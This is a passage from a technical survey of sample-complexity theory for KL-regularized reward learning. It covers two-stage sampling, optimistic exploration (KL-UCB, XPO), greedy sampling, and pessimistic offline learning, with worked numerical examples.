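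Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under local KL-ball coverage. The proof uses the quadratic inequality but moves directly from π_0 to π_γ, so the local coefficient C multiplies η/ε. They leave open whether coverage can be additive under this measure too. The next table compares the three results at η = 4, omitting constants and logarithms and setting C and D² to the same value.

| Coverage coefficient | Target ε | Older analysis, C²/ε² | Local coverage, Cη/ε | Two stages, η²D² + η/ε |
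|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 560 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10,000,000,000 | 400,000 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10,000,000,000 | 400,000 | 40,160 |

With a coefficient of 1,000 and ε = 0.01, almost all of the two-stage total comes from the first stage. The second term is larger only when ε is below 1/(ηD²), which is 0.025 for a coefficient of 10 and 0.00025 for 1,000. Coverage therefore still matters even though the two terms are added. If π_0 covers the good responses badly, η²D² can exceed any realistic number of ratings.

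### What goes wrong if the first stage is too short

Suppose a shorter first stage had given C a fitted reward of 0.5 instead of 0.75, with A and B unchanged. The error on C would then be 0.4, above the threshold of 0.25 for η = 4. The intermediate policy would still produce C 10% of the time, as π_0 does, so the second stage would be no worse than sampling more from π_0.

With a weaker penalty, the same error does much more damage. At η = 20 the threshold is 0.05, and the intermediate policy gives C only 2.6% of the time, although the best policy for that η gives it 99% of the time. The second stage would then collect fewer ratings of C than sampling from π_0 would have, so the developer would learn more slowly that C is the best response.

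The value of m grows with η² because a weaker penalty lets reward errors change the policy more. The first estimates therefore have to be more accurate before it is safe to sample from a policy based on them.

### A lower bound

Zhao and colleagues construct a family of hard problems to show that no algorithm can do much better. Each problem has M equally likely prompts with two possible responses each, and π_0 gives each response half the time. Ratings are 0 or 1, and for every prompt one response has an expected reward of ½ + c and the other ½. Either response can be the better one, independently of the other prompts, so there are 2^M possible reward functions.

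On each prompt, telling an expected reward of ½ from one of ½ + c takes on the order of 1/c² ratings. With fewer, the learner is close to guessing. The best it can do without knowing which response is better is to keep giving each half the time, which costs

(1/η) log cosh(ηc/2),

where cosh u is the average of e^u and e^−u. For small values of ηc this is about ηc²/8, and for large values it is about c/2.

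| Difference in reward, c | Cost at η = 4 | Cost at η = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | 0.0012 | 0.023 |

Halving c always quadruples the number of ratings needed to tell the responses apart. At η = 4, it also cuts the gap caused by not telling them apart to a quarter, so the number of ratings needed for a gap of ε grows as 1/ε. At η = 400, halving c only halves the gap, so the number of ratings grows as 1/ε².

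Over all M prompts, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

M · min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

ratings. The theorem has log N in place of M. The proof in the paper gives N = M for this class, but the class has 2^M members and any two differ by c somewhere, so log N is M log 2. With that correction, the construction supports the theorem as stated.

The two rates are equal at ε = 1/η. At η = 4, this threshold is 0.25, and any useful target is well below it, so the fast rate applies. At η = 1,000, the threshold is 0.001, so a target of 0.01 is above it and the penalty is too weak to speed up learning. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* uses the same contrast in its lower bound, where misjudging a reward by Δ under a strong penalty causes regret on the order of ηΔ² instead of Δ.

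At the other extreme, a very strong penalty makes ratings unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the starting model π_0 already has a gap of at most η/8, which is 0.01 when η = 0.08. This bound is a one-step version of a result that Liu proves for longer problems.

The lower bound matches the η/ε term of the two-stage result but has no term like η²D². So it doesn't show that a long first stage is unavoidable, and a different algorithm might need fewer ratings when coverage is poor.

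The bound holds however the learner chooses responses, because a rating of any response carries little information. Liu (2026) notes in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the bound therefore also applies to algorithms that use only a fixed dataset.

### The constants

The proof by Zhao and colleagues gives explicit constants. The first stage needs

m ≥ 128 η²D²B² log(2N/δ).

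For the second stage, combining the error bound with the factor e⁴ gives

n ≥ 43 e⁴ · (η/ε) · B² log(2N/δ).

With η = 4, D² = 10, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and a logarithm of 10, the first stage needs about 205,000 ratings and the second about 9.4 million. A logarithm of 10 is roughly right for the three-response table if each reward can take ten values. The proof requires a much finer grid of reward values, which would raise the logarithm to about 35 and multiply both figures by 3.5.

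By the approximation used for the 80 ratings, the example needs about 43 ratings from π_0, or 25 from π*, for an average gap of 0.01. Most of the difference between these counts and the guarantee's comes from worst-case steps in the proof, including the factor of 55 for a ratio that is really 1.5 and the constants in the least-squares bound. Very little comes from the guarantee holding with high probability, which is somewhat stronger than holding on average.

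The constants in the lower bound are also loose, so it understates the number of ratings needed. For 1,000 prompts in the hard construction, with η = 4 and ε = 0.001, the lower bound is about 2,000 ratings and the upper bound about 8 billion. For a reward model with billions of parameters, log N is far larger, and so is the upper bound.

Like the least-squares bound, these formulas are more useful for predicting how a budget should change than for setting one. Once the target gap ε is small, halving it should roughly double the number of second-stage ratings and leave the number of first-stage ratings unchanged. Doubling η should double the second-stage number and quadruple the first-stage number. These predictions assume that the upper bound scales in the same way as the number of ratings actually needed, which the lower bound confirms only for the second stage.

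### Simulations

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data. Each prompt was a random point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and there were five possible responses. Each response had a hidden ten-dimensional vector, and its reward was the inner product of that vector with the prompt. π_0 chose uniformly among the five responses.

The team compared mixed sampling, with m = n, to collecting the same total number of samples from π_0 alone, and repeated each trial ten times. They ran the simulation with ratings and also with comparisons. For comparisons, they report that mixed sampling reduced the suboptimality gap by a large margin. The strength of the penalty also markedly affected how many samples learning took, as the theory predicts.

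This set-up is much easier than training a language model because the reward class contains the true reward and, with five responses, the planning step can be done exactly.

Coverage is also close to ideal. If prompts are spread evenly over the sphere, D² is 50, which equals the number of unknown parameters and is the lowest value any sampling policy could achieve. So the improvement can't come from repairing poor coverage. More likely, mixed sampling helped by moving ratings towards the responses that the final policy gives often, as in the 80-rating example. The simulation doesn't test the additive dependence on D², which matters most when π_0 rarely gives good responses.

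Liu's simulations test the change from one rate to the other on a small problem with an effective length of 40 steps. The learner knows the rewards but must estimate how its actions affect what happens next, and it draws the same number of samples for every action. At all four penalty strengths tested, the gap fell like 1/√n at first, then like 1/n once the estimation errors were small compared with 1/η. Between 100 and 30 million samples per action, the gap stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve. Here too, the constants were far smaller than those in the proof, and most of the sample sizes were below the minimum at which the theorem applies.

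## Choosing what to sample when the starting model covers too little

The two-stage method works well only if π_0 gives good responses often enough for the first stage to find them. Suppose π_0 gives response C one time in a million instead of one time in ten, and gives A 60% of the time and B almost 40% of the time. The coverage coefficient D² is then about a million. The first stage needs on the order of η²D² ratings, which is 16 million at η = 4 and 6.4 billion at η = 80.

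The loss from never discovering C depends on η. At η = 4, the best policy gives C only about five times in a million, and a learner that never discovers C loses about 0.000001 in J. At η = 80, the best policy almost always gives C, and the same learner loses 0.14. A weak penalty (large η) therefore makes rare responses valuable, but ratings of π_0's responses provide almost no information about them.

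The alternative is to update the policy over many rounds, so that each rating influences which response people rate next.

### KL-UCB

In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues use optimism, a standard idea in bandit theory. The learner adds a bonus to the fitted reward of each response, and the bonus is larger for responses whose reward is less certain. If a response with a high optimistic reward really is good, the learner gains by choosing it. If it isn't, the rating corrects the estimate. Their algorithm is called KL-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Each round has four steps:

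1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy π_t, and collect a rating.
2. Fit R̂ to all the ratings so far by least squares.
3. Compute the bonus b(x, a).
4. Use the planning oracle to compute the next policy, which is proportional to π_0 · exp(η(R̂ + b)).

The next table shows the effect of a bonus after the first forty ratings in the original example, where C has probability 10% under π_0. We set η = 4 and make the bonus twice the typical error of each average.

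| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Fitted reward | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Bonus | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.250 |
| Optimistic reward | 0.477 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| Policy without the bonus | 0.322 | 0.438 | 0.240 |
| Policy with the bonus | 0.253 | 0.407 | 0.341 |

The bonus raises the policy's probability of giving C from 24% to 34%, close to the best policy's 37%. The close match is partly luck, because the four ratings of C happened to be too low. If they had been too high, the bonus would have made the policy give C too often until more ratings arrived.

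For a general class of reward functions, KL-UCB measures uncertainty by

U(x, a) = sup |R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a)| / √(λ + Σ (R₁(x_i, a_i) − R₂(x_i, a_i))²).

The supremum is over pairs of reward functions that fit the ratings nearly as well as R̂ does, the sum is over the responses rated so far, and λ is a positive constant. U is large if two such functions agree on the rated responses but disagree on this one. The bonus is βU, capped at 1.

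For a table, U is about 1/√n for a response with n ratings. For a linear model, it is at most about √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which also determined the typical error in the section on least squares. In the model based on the number of worked examples, this expression equals 0.42 for C and 0.91 for a response with ten worked examples, so the bonus also applies to responses that nobody has rated.

The multiplier β must be large enough that, with high probability, R̂ is within b of R* for every response in every round. This requires β² to be of order log(NT/δ), where N is the number of functions in the class, T is the number of rounds and δ is the probability of failure. The printed theorem sets β, rather than β², to 16 log(NT/δ). This appears to be a slip, since the stated regret bound follows only from the smaller value.

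Even the smaller value of β is conservative. With N = 1,000, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 16, and a response needs about 270 ratings before its bonus falls below the cap of 1. While every response's bonus is at the cap, the bonuses cancel and the policy is the same as with no bonus.

### The eluder dimension

The regret bound for KL-UCB depends on how often a response can still be surprising after the learner has seen many others. The eluder dimension measures this:

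d_E = sup Σ min(1, U_t²),

where U_t is the uncertainty about the response in round t, given the earlier rounds. The sum is over T rounds and the supremum is over all possible sequences of prompts and responses.

For the three-response table with λ = 1, a response with n earlier ratings contributes 1/(n + 1) to the total. The total is largest when the ratings are spread evenly, which gives 3 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) = 15.6 over 300 rounds. Over 30,000 rounds, a hundred times as many, it less than doubles, to 29.4. For a linear model with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d log T.

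Unlike D², the eluder dimension d_E doesn't depend on π_0. If the probability of C under π_0 falls to one in a million, D² rises from 10 to a million and d_E stays the same.

Optimism helps only if the reward model generalises, so that ratings of some responses help predict the rewards of others. Suppose each function in the class gives a reward of 1 to a single response and 0 to all the rest, and each response has its own function. Earlier ratings then barely help predict the reward of a new response. With 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses, d_E equals T, so the regret bound grows at least as fast as the number of rounds.

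### Why it helps to overestimate rewards

Let Δ = R̂ + b − R* be the error of the optimistic reward. The identity in the previous section gives the suboptimality gap of π_t in terms of the variance of Δ under the policies π_γ, which run from the best policy at γ = 0 to π_t at γ = 1. The ratings come from π_t, but the identity involves errors under policies the learner never uses. The two-stage method needs good coverage to relate those errors to the ratings.

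Optimism connects them in another way. If the bonuses are large enough, Δ is at least zero for every response. Raising γ then moves probability towards responses with a larger Δ, and therefore a larger Δ². So the average of Δ² is highest at γ = 1, under the policy that the learner is actually using. The variance is never more than the average of Δ², and the weight γ in the identity integrates to ½, which gives

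J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (η/2) E_{π_t}[Δ²] ≤ 2η E_{π_t}[b²].

The second inequality holds because R̂ is within b of R*, so Δ is at most 2b. Zhao and colleagues prove the result with 4η rather than 2η because they use a single intermediate γ instead of the integral.

This argument fails when the fitted reward is too low. In the earlier example with η = 20 and a fitted reward of 0.5 for C, the policy produces C only 2.6% of the time. The expression (η/2) E[Δ²] under that policy is 0.048, but the true gap is 0.232. The policy rarely produces C, so the large error on C adds little to the average, and few new ratings arrive to correct it.

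With optimistic rewards, a round can only be costly if the policy gives responses with large bonuses. Those are the responses that people are about to rate, so costly rounds are also informative ones. Adding up the squared bonuses over T rounds gives at most about β²d_E, and regret is therefore of order

η · d_E · log(NT/δ).

Squaring the bonuses before summing them gives logarithmic regret, instead of the √T regret from the older proofs in the previous section, which sum the bonuses themselves. If people rate one response 10,000 times, its bonuses shrink like 1/√i, where i is the number of ratings so far. The sum of 1/√i is then about 199, while the sum of the squares, 1/i, is only 9.8.

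### When the penalty is too weak to help

For a single prompt with K responses, the threshold mentioned earlier, η = √(T/K), separates logarithmic regret from √T regret. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* proves this for a version of KL-UCB that uses the bonus √(2 log(TK/δ)/n) and clips each optimistic reward to [0, 1]. Up to logarithms of K and 1/δ, the algorithm's regret is at most of order ηK log²T below the threshold and √(KT log T) above it.

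One factor of log T comes from the size of the bonuses, and the other from summing 1/i for each response. Zhao and colleagues' general bound gives ηK² log²T here, so the new analysis improves on it by a factor of K.

For a given η, regret grows like √T up to a threshold of η²K rounds and roughly logarithmically afterwards. The next table shows the corresponding lower bounds for ten responses and 100,000 rounds, omitting constants and factors of log K.

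| η | Round at which growth slows, η²K | Regret that no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 258 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 644 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The paper proves these lower bounds with two constructions. In the one for a weak penalty, one response has an expected reward of Δ and the others have 0, except that one of the others may have an expected reward of 2Δ, unknown to the learner. With Δ of order √(K/T), a learner can't reliably find the better response in T rounds. A learner that misses it loses about Δ per round, or order √(KT) in total.

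This construction gives too small a bound when the penalty is strong. The best policy then stays close to π_0, which is uniform here, so it gives the secret response only about one time in K. Missing that response costs about ηΔ²/K instead of Δ. The construction for strong penalties therefore makes half the responses uncertain, each worth either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. By round t, a learner can't tell these apart if Δ is about √(K/t). Its mistakes on all of them together cost about ηK/t in that round. Adding this up from round η²K to round T gives

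ηK log(T/(η²K)).

The upper bound for strong penalties has one more factor of log T than the lower bound. At 100,000 rounds that factor is 11.5, so the true regret could be well above the values for η = 4 and η = 20 in the table. The paper suggests that the extra factor comes mainly from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability across all rounds.

In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the threshold was η = 500. The team tried η = 5, 20, 100 and 500, as well as no penalty, and recorded the worst regret over many reward gaps. Regret grew like √T without a penalty, but with one its growth slowed over time, and slowed more at smaller η, as the theory predicts.

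The same version of KL-UCB also handles the one-in-a-million response, C. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, every optimistic reward starts at 1, so the learner samples from π_0 for roughly the first hundred rounds. As ratings of A and B accumulate, their optimistic rewards fall, while C's stays at 1. At η = 80, C becomes about as likely as B when B's optimistic reward falls to 0.84, which takes about 390 ratings of B. The learner therefore starts to sample C regularly after roughly 500 rounds, whereas sampling from π_0 would take a million rounds on average to produce a single C.

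### Exploring with comparisons

Two earlier methods explore deliberately but have guarantees of the slower, 1/ε² kind.

The iterative method of Xiong and colleagues uses two policies in each round. The main policy maximises the regularised objective with the current fitted reward and no bonus. The second policy, called the enhancer, is chosen to give responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the main policy's. To keep the enhancer close to the main policy, the method requires that the KL divergence between them, measured from the enhancer to the main policy and multiplied by 1/η, not exceed a measure of the information gained by sampling from the enhancer. People then compare responses from the two policies. Because the enhancer handles exploration, only the main policy has to perform well. With d features, the method needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons.

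For a language model, the enhancer is hard to compute. A common substitute is to sample several responses and use the best of them as the second response in each comparison.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, avoid the second policy by adding one term to the DPO loss. Their method, XPO, samples one response from the current policy and one from π_0, asks which is better, and then trains the policy to minimise

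DPO loss + α Σ log π(ã_i|x_i),

where the ã_i are the responses that came from π_0. The added term lowers the probability of π_0's typical responses, which leaves more probability for unusual ones.

This is a form of optimism, although it uses no explicit bonus. As the section on planning showed, a policy π implies that the reward for each response is V(x), the highest achievable value of J for the prompt, plus 1/η times the log of π(a|x)/π_0(a|x). If a response sampled from π_0 keeps the same reward but becomes less likely under π, the implied V(x) rises. So among policies that explain the comparisons about equally well, the added term selects one that implies a high achievable value.

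To reach a target gap of ε, Xie and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of C log|Π|/ε² comparisons, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and C is the coverability of the policy class. This is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as is usual for Bradley–Terry comparisons. Coverability measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the candidate policies, whether or not π_0 resembles that distribution. With three responses, C is at most 3 even if π_0 gives one of them one time in a million.

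In theory, KL-UCB's logarithmic regret is a substantial improvement on this rate, but XPO has the advantage that developers can train a language model with it. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. Xie et al. report that concurrent papers by Cen et al. and Zhang et al. also found benefits from similar bonuses. These early results make exploration bonuses look promising, but they don't test the theory's predictions about how the saving changes with η or with the coverage of π_0.

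### Sampling without a bonus

Computing U for a neural network is impractical because it requires searching over pairs of networks for every response. Wu and colleagues show that KL regularisation lets a learner omit the bonus. Their greedy algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from π_0, collects a comparison, refits the reward, and plans with the fitted reward unchanged. Its regret still grows only logarithmically with T.

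Without a penalty, greedy learning can fail permanently. If the first few ratings of the best response are low by chance, the learner never chooses it again and never corrects its estimate. With a penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that the planning oracle returns gives each response between e^−η and e^η times its probability under π_0, so the learner keeps collecting ratings of every response that π_0 can produce.

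The proof uses this fact in place of optimism. The gap depends on squared errors under an intermediate policy π_γ. π_γ gives each response at most e^η times its probability under π_0, and π_0 gives it at most e^η times its probability under the current policy. The squared error under π_γ is therefore at most e^(2η) times the squared error under the current policy. The rest of the argument is much the same as for KL-UCB.

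The drawback is a factor that the main theorem gives as e^η, but in the detailed proof the constant multiplying the eluder dimension and log(NT/δ) is 4η · e^(2η+1).

| η | e^2η | Full constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 80 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 130,000 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

A policy's gap can't exceed 2 if the true and fitted rewards both lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for at least the first 65,000 rounds at η = 4, and for any number of ratings people could collect at η = 20. The constant for KL-UCB grows only in proportion to η.

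The factor e^2η is probably too pessimistic for most of training. As in the two-stage proof, once every reward error is below 1/η, no response is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely under π_γ as under the current policy. This suggests that the exponential factor applies in the early rounds, before the learner can roughly estimate every reward. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential dependence is necessary.

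A result by Xie and colleagues indicates that some exponential dependence on η is real. They analyse Online DPO, which samples both responses from the latest policy and has no bonus. For any η above about 11.5, they construct a problem with just two responses in which π_0 rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy in the first ½ · e^(η/8) rounds has a gap of at least 1/8. This is about 6 rounds at η = 20 and 11,000 at η = 80. The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues instead takes its second response from π_0, but that wouldn't reveal the better response quickly either.

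The same problem arises with the one-in-a-million response, C. A greedy learner that has never seen C must still estimate its reward. If the fit gives C a reward of 0.5 and B its true reward of 0.6, at η = 80 the learner makes C even rarer than under π_0. If the fit gives unseen responses a reward of 1, the learner will find C, but only because that default is optimistic.

In simulations, Wu and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic sampling with six possible responses and five-dimensional prompts. With Bradley–Terry comparisons, the optimistic version added a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times the uncertainty. Over five repetitions, regret grew at a similar rate for all versions, though greedy sampling ended with slightly more. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3.

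The main comparison used η = 1, where a response can't become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under π_0. The policies therefore can't move far from π_0, so the bonus has little to correct. The experiment supports greedy sampling under a strong penalty but doesn't test the large values of η at which the two methods should differ.

Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can explain, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal is then to find a policy that does well against every other policy, with a KL penalty on both sides. Greedy sampling again has logarithmic regret, the first such result for these preferences, although the constant grows like e^9η.

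The same reasoning applies to a fixed dataset. With Bradley–Terry comparisons, planning once with the fitted reward gives a gap of at most ε if the number of comparisons is at least

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε.

C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from π_0, and is 1 if the data match π_0 exactly. The dataset doesn't have to cover the best policy separately, because that policy's probabilities are always within a factor of e^η of π_0's. At η = 4, ε = 0.01 and C = 1, the formula gives about 19 million comparisons, leaving out the logarithm. Earlier methods for fixed data instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

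### How many responses the model has to generate

All these results count only ratings, but a learner also has to generate responses, and it can generate many that nobody rates. KL-UCB may choose C almost every time, but if π_0 generates C one time in a million, rejection sampling takes about a million draws to produce it once.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count draws and ratings separately. They study policies proportional to π_0 · exp(ηθ·φ), where φ is a list of d features and θ is the list of learned weights. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. Their coverage coefficient C* is the largest ratio of π*(a|x) to π_0(a|x), so it measures coverage of the best policy only. It is 3.7 in the original example at η = 4, and about a million for the one-in-a-million response at η = 80.

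They prove that good coverage isn't necessary for learning from few ratings but is necessary for learning with few draws. In the worst case, an algorithm must either collect ratings for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or make at least on the order of

min(e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C*)

draws. The construction hides one good response that π_0 rarely gives. A learner can search for weights θ that make this response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Or it can keep drawing from π_0 until the response turns up, which takes about C* draws. The bound holds even if the learner can draw directly from any policy in the class.

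Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit while using few ratings:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from π_0. Request ratings for a pair only if the difference between its features is still uncertain.
2. Fit the reward by least squares.
3. Compute a policy from the fitted reward, but treat the reward difference as zero wherever it is still too uncertain.
4. Use rejection sampling from π_0 to draw a response from this policy, collect ratings for it and for a second response from π_0, and return to step 2.

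Step 1 limits the number of ratings, however many pairs the model generates, because each informative pair makes similar pairs less uncertain. Step 3 keeps the new policy from moving so far from π_0 that rejection sampling becomes impractical.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε below 1/η, the number of ratings is of order ηd²/ε and does not depend on coverage. The number of draws is of order C*η² times the square of the number of ratings. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ten features with η = 4 and ε = 0.01 require 40,000 ratings and, for C* = 3.7, about 95 billion draws. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the number of draws. Each answer from the final policy also takes about C* draws.

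Generating more responses to reduce the number of ratings needed is worthwhile when people provide the ratings and responses take little compute to generate. It is less attractive when a program checks the answers, because generating a response may then take more compute than rating it.

Foster and colleagues show that, for their class of policies, a better training loss can't in general remove the need for the extra draws. Suppose an algorithm only collects ratings for responses sampled from policies in the class, as XPO and Online DPO do. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such algorithm can be guaranteed both to need few ratings and to run in polynomial time, even if its running time is allowed to grow with e^η.

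The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that as many clauses as possible hold. Each response corresponds to a clause, and each θ to an assignment. Unless θ satisfies many clauses, the policy almost always gives an empty response, whose rating contains no information. Finding a policy that gives informative responses therefore requires solving the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids this problem because it chooses which of π_0's responses to rate, instead of relying on a trained policy to produce informative ones.

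Xie and colleagues had already noted that XPO's added term makes its loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the minimum. The hardness result implies that no method can always find it efficiently. But the result concerns worst-case problems and doesn't rule out good results on ordinary language tasks.

Exploring one token or one step at a time can require far fewer draws. If the best policy makes each of 200 tokens twice as likely as π_0 does, the whole response is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times as likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is possible only if η is at least 139. If the learner can return to a partial response and try different continuations, the ratio at each step is only 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of draws depends on this smaller ratio. The algorithm requires the best policy to have the simple linear form at every token as well, which doesn't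 follow from a linear reward for the whole response. It also works when each step is a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

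## Deciding between fresh ratings and a fixed dataset

The two-stage method and KL-UCB both need raters who are available after the policy has changed. A developer with only an old set of ratings faces the offline version of the problem, in which the reward is fitted once and the policy is computed once from that fit. If the fitted reward is too high for some response, no later rating will correct it. The standard remedy is pessimism, which lowers each response's fitted reward by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate.

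### Planning with an uncertainty penalty

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, analyse an algorithm of this kind called KL-PCB. (The lead author is Qingyue Zhao. Heyang Zhao, who led the work on two-stage sampling and KL-UCB, is a co-author.) The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take n ratings of responses sampled from π_0.
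2. Fit R̂ by least squares.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ(x, a) from the fitted reward of each response.
4. Use the planning oracle once, which gives a policy proportional to π_0 · exp(η(R̂ − Γ)).

The penalty Γ comes from the least-squares bound, which limits the mean squared error under π_0 to about β² = 43 log(2N/δ)/n for rewards between 0 and 1. To bound the error on a single response, let D²(x, a) be the coverage coefficient for that response alone. The coefficient D² from the section on two-stage sampling is the largest of these values. If Γ = βD(x, a), then with high probability the true reward is at least R̂ − Γ for every response.

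Pessimism works like insurance, and it has a cost. Take the forty ratings from the running example, set η = 20, and subtract the amounts that the KL-UCB example added as bonuses: 0.102 for A, 0.144 for B and 0.250 for C. Planning with the plain fitted reward gives C 80% of the time, and planning with the penalised reward gives it 32% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether the four ratings of C were too low or too high:

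| True reward of C | Gap using R̂ | Gap using R̂ − Γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the ratings were too low) | 0.024 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 (the ratings were too high) | 0.103 | 0.021 |

In the second case, the first policy produces C so often that fresh ratings would soon correct it, but a fixed dataset never would.

### Covering the best policy is enough

The benefit of pessimism in the theory is that the dataset only has to cover the best policy. The argument mirrors the one for optimism. Let Δ = R̂ − Γ − R* be the error of the penalised reward, and let π_γ again run from the best policy at γ = 0 to the learned policy at γ = 1. If the penalties are large enough, Δ is zero or negative for every response. Raising γ moves probability towards responses with a higher Δ, which are now the ones with the smallest errors. So the average of Δ² is highest at γ = 0, under the best policy, and the identity for the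 suboptimality gap gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2) E_π*[Δ²] ≤ 2η E_π*[Γ²].

Zhao and colleagues prove the first inequality with η in place of η/2. Replacing Γ² with β²D²(x, a) leaves the average of D²(x, a) under the best policy. This average, D²_π*, is the single-policy coverage coefficient. The number of ratings needed for a gap of ε is of order

ηD²_π* · log N/ε.

Xiong and colleagues had also analysed the offline problem, with a bound of order 1/ε². Applying the two-stage analysis to a fixed dataset gives a bound of order 1/ε, but with the larger coefficient D².

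A second measure of single-policy coverage, C^π*, is the largest ratio of π*(a|x) to π_0(a|x) and ignores the reward class. In the example at η = 4, D² is 10, D²_π* is 5.3 and C^π* is 3.7. Neither single-policy measure bounds the other in general, because only D²_π* depends on how well the reward model generalises.

The difference between covering one policy and covering all of them can be large. When π_0 gives C one time in a million, D² is about a million. At η = 4, the best policy almost never gives C, and D²_π* is 7.1. At η = 80, the best policy almost always gives C, and D²_π* is also about a million.

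### Why the coverage factor stays

Coverage multiplies 1/ε in this bound, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can avoid this. For any C between 2 and e^(η/4), they construct a problem with C^π* at most C that takes on the order of

C · log N · min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

ratings, once ε is small enough.

If π_0 gives a response with probability 1/C, only about n/C of the n ratings in a fixed dataset are of that response, so the learner can't detect a difference in its reward smaller than about √(C/n). If the best policy gives the response often, missing such a difference lowers the regularised objective by about η times the square of the difference, or ηC/n. Reducing this loss to ε therefore takes on the order of ηC/ε ratings. A learner with access to raters would sample the response more often as soon as it looked promising, and the number of ratings needed would no longer depend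 on C.

The theorem covers only a narrow range of C when the penalty is strong (small η). The upper limit is 2.7 at η = 4 and 148 at η = 20. There has to be some limit, because C^π* can't exceed e^η when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The same paper shows that the coverage factor depends on the choice of penalty. With a χ² penalty, like the one Huang and colleagues proposed to replace KL, the number of ratings needed is of order η · log N/ε, with no coverage coefficient and no need for pessimism. This penalty rises so steeply that the best policy stays near responses that π_0 often gives. The developer gives up some potential reward in exchange, so the result doesn't mean that a χ² policy is better.

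Simulations agreed with both results. On problems with two responses, the gap fell like 1/n. Poorer coverage widened the gap under the KL penalty but had no effect under the χ² penalty. A bandit built from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, showed a similar contrast, although there the effect of coverage under KL faded as the dataset grew.

### Finite sets, forward KL and several steps

The upper bound above contains D²_π* and the lower bound contains C^π*, so they don't quite match. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close this difference for S prompts with A responses each and no generalisation between them. Up to logarithms, the best achievable gap after n ratings is

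- ηSAC^π*/n if n is above η²SAC^π*, and
- √(SAC^π*/n) if n is below it.

For the three responses in the example, the threshold is about 180 ratings at η = 4 and 12,000 at η = 20. Below the threshold, the penalty is too weak to speed up learning, as in the online case.

Proving the lower bound for a weak penalty required a new kind of hard problem, in which a third of the responses tie for best. Without a penalty, a learner only has to find one of them, but the KL-regularised policy spreads its probability over all of them, which keeps C^π* small. The problem can then be made harder in other ways. Earlier constructions had a single best response, and their lower bounds missed a factor of √A.

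Ji and colleagues subtract √(4 log(2SA/δ)/k) from the average of k ratings. With δ = 0.05, this penalty is 0.89 for A, 1.26 for B and 2.19 for C after the forty ratings. At η = 4, the resulting policy gives C 0.3% of the time and has a gap of 0.154, worse than the starting model's 0.064. The penalty is large because it allows for noise with σ = 1, four times the noise in the example, and has to hold for every response at once. A developer would have to tune it on held-out data instead of taking it from the theorem.

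Some training methods penalise the forward KL divergence, KL(π_0‖π), which averages over the starting model's responses and so mainly penalises a policy for abandoning them. The best policy then has the form π_0(a)/(η(λ − R(a))), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At η = 4 in the example, this policy is (0.27, 0.21, 0.51), which puts more weight on C than the best policy under the usual penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that pessimism also achieves the 1/ε rate with the forward KL penalty, using on the order of ηC^π*D²_π* · log N/ε ratings. The paper's lower bound has no coverage factor, so how much coverage matters for this penalty remains open.

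For problems with H steps, Hao and colleagues compare the same learning algorithm with and without pessimism. Both bounds scale as 1/ε. Without pessimism, the bound also contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 26 billion for η = 4 and H = 2. For a single step, this factor is e^(2η), the same as in the greedy result for fixed comparisons in the previous section. Pessimism removes the exponential factor, leaving a bound of ηH⁷SAC^π*/ε.

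### What fresh ratings change in the theory

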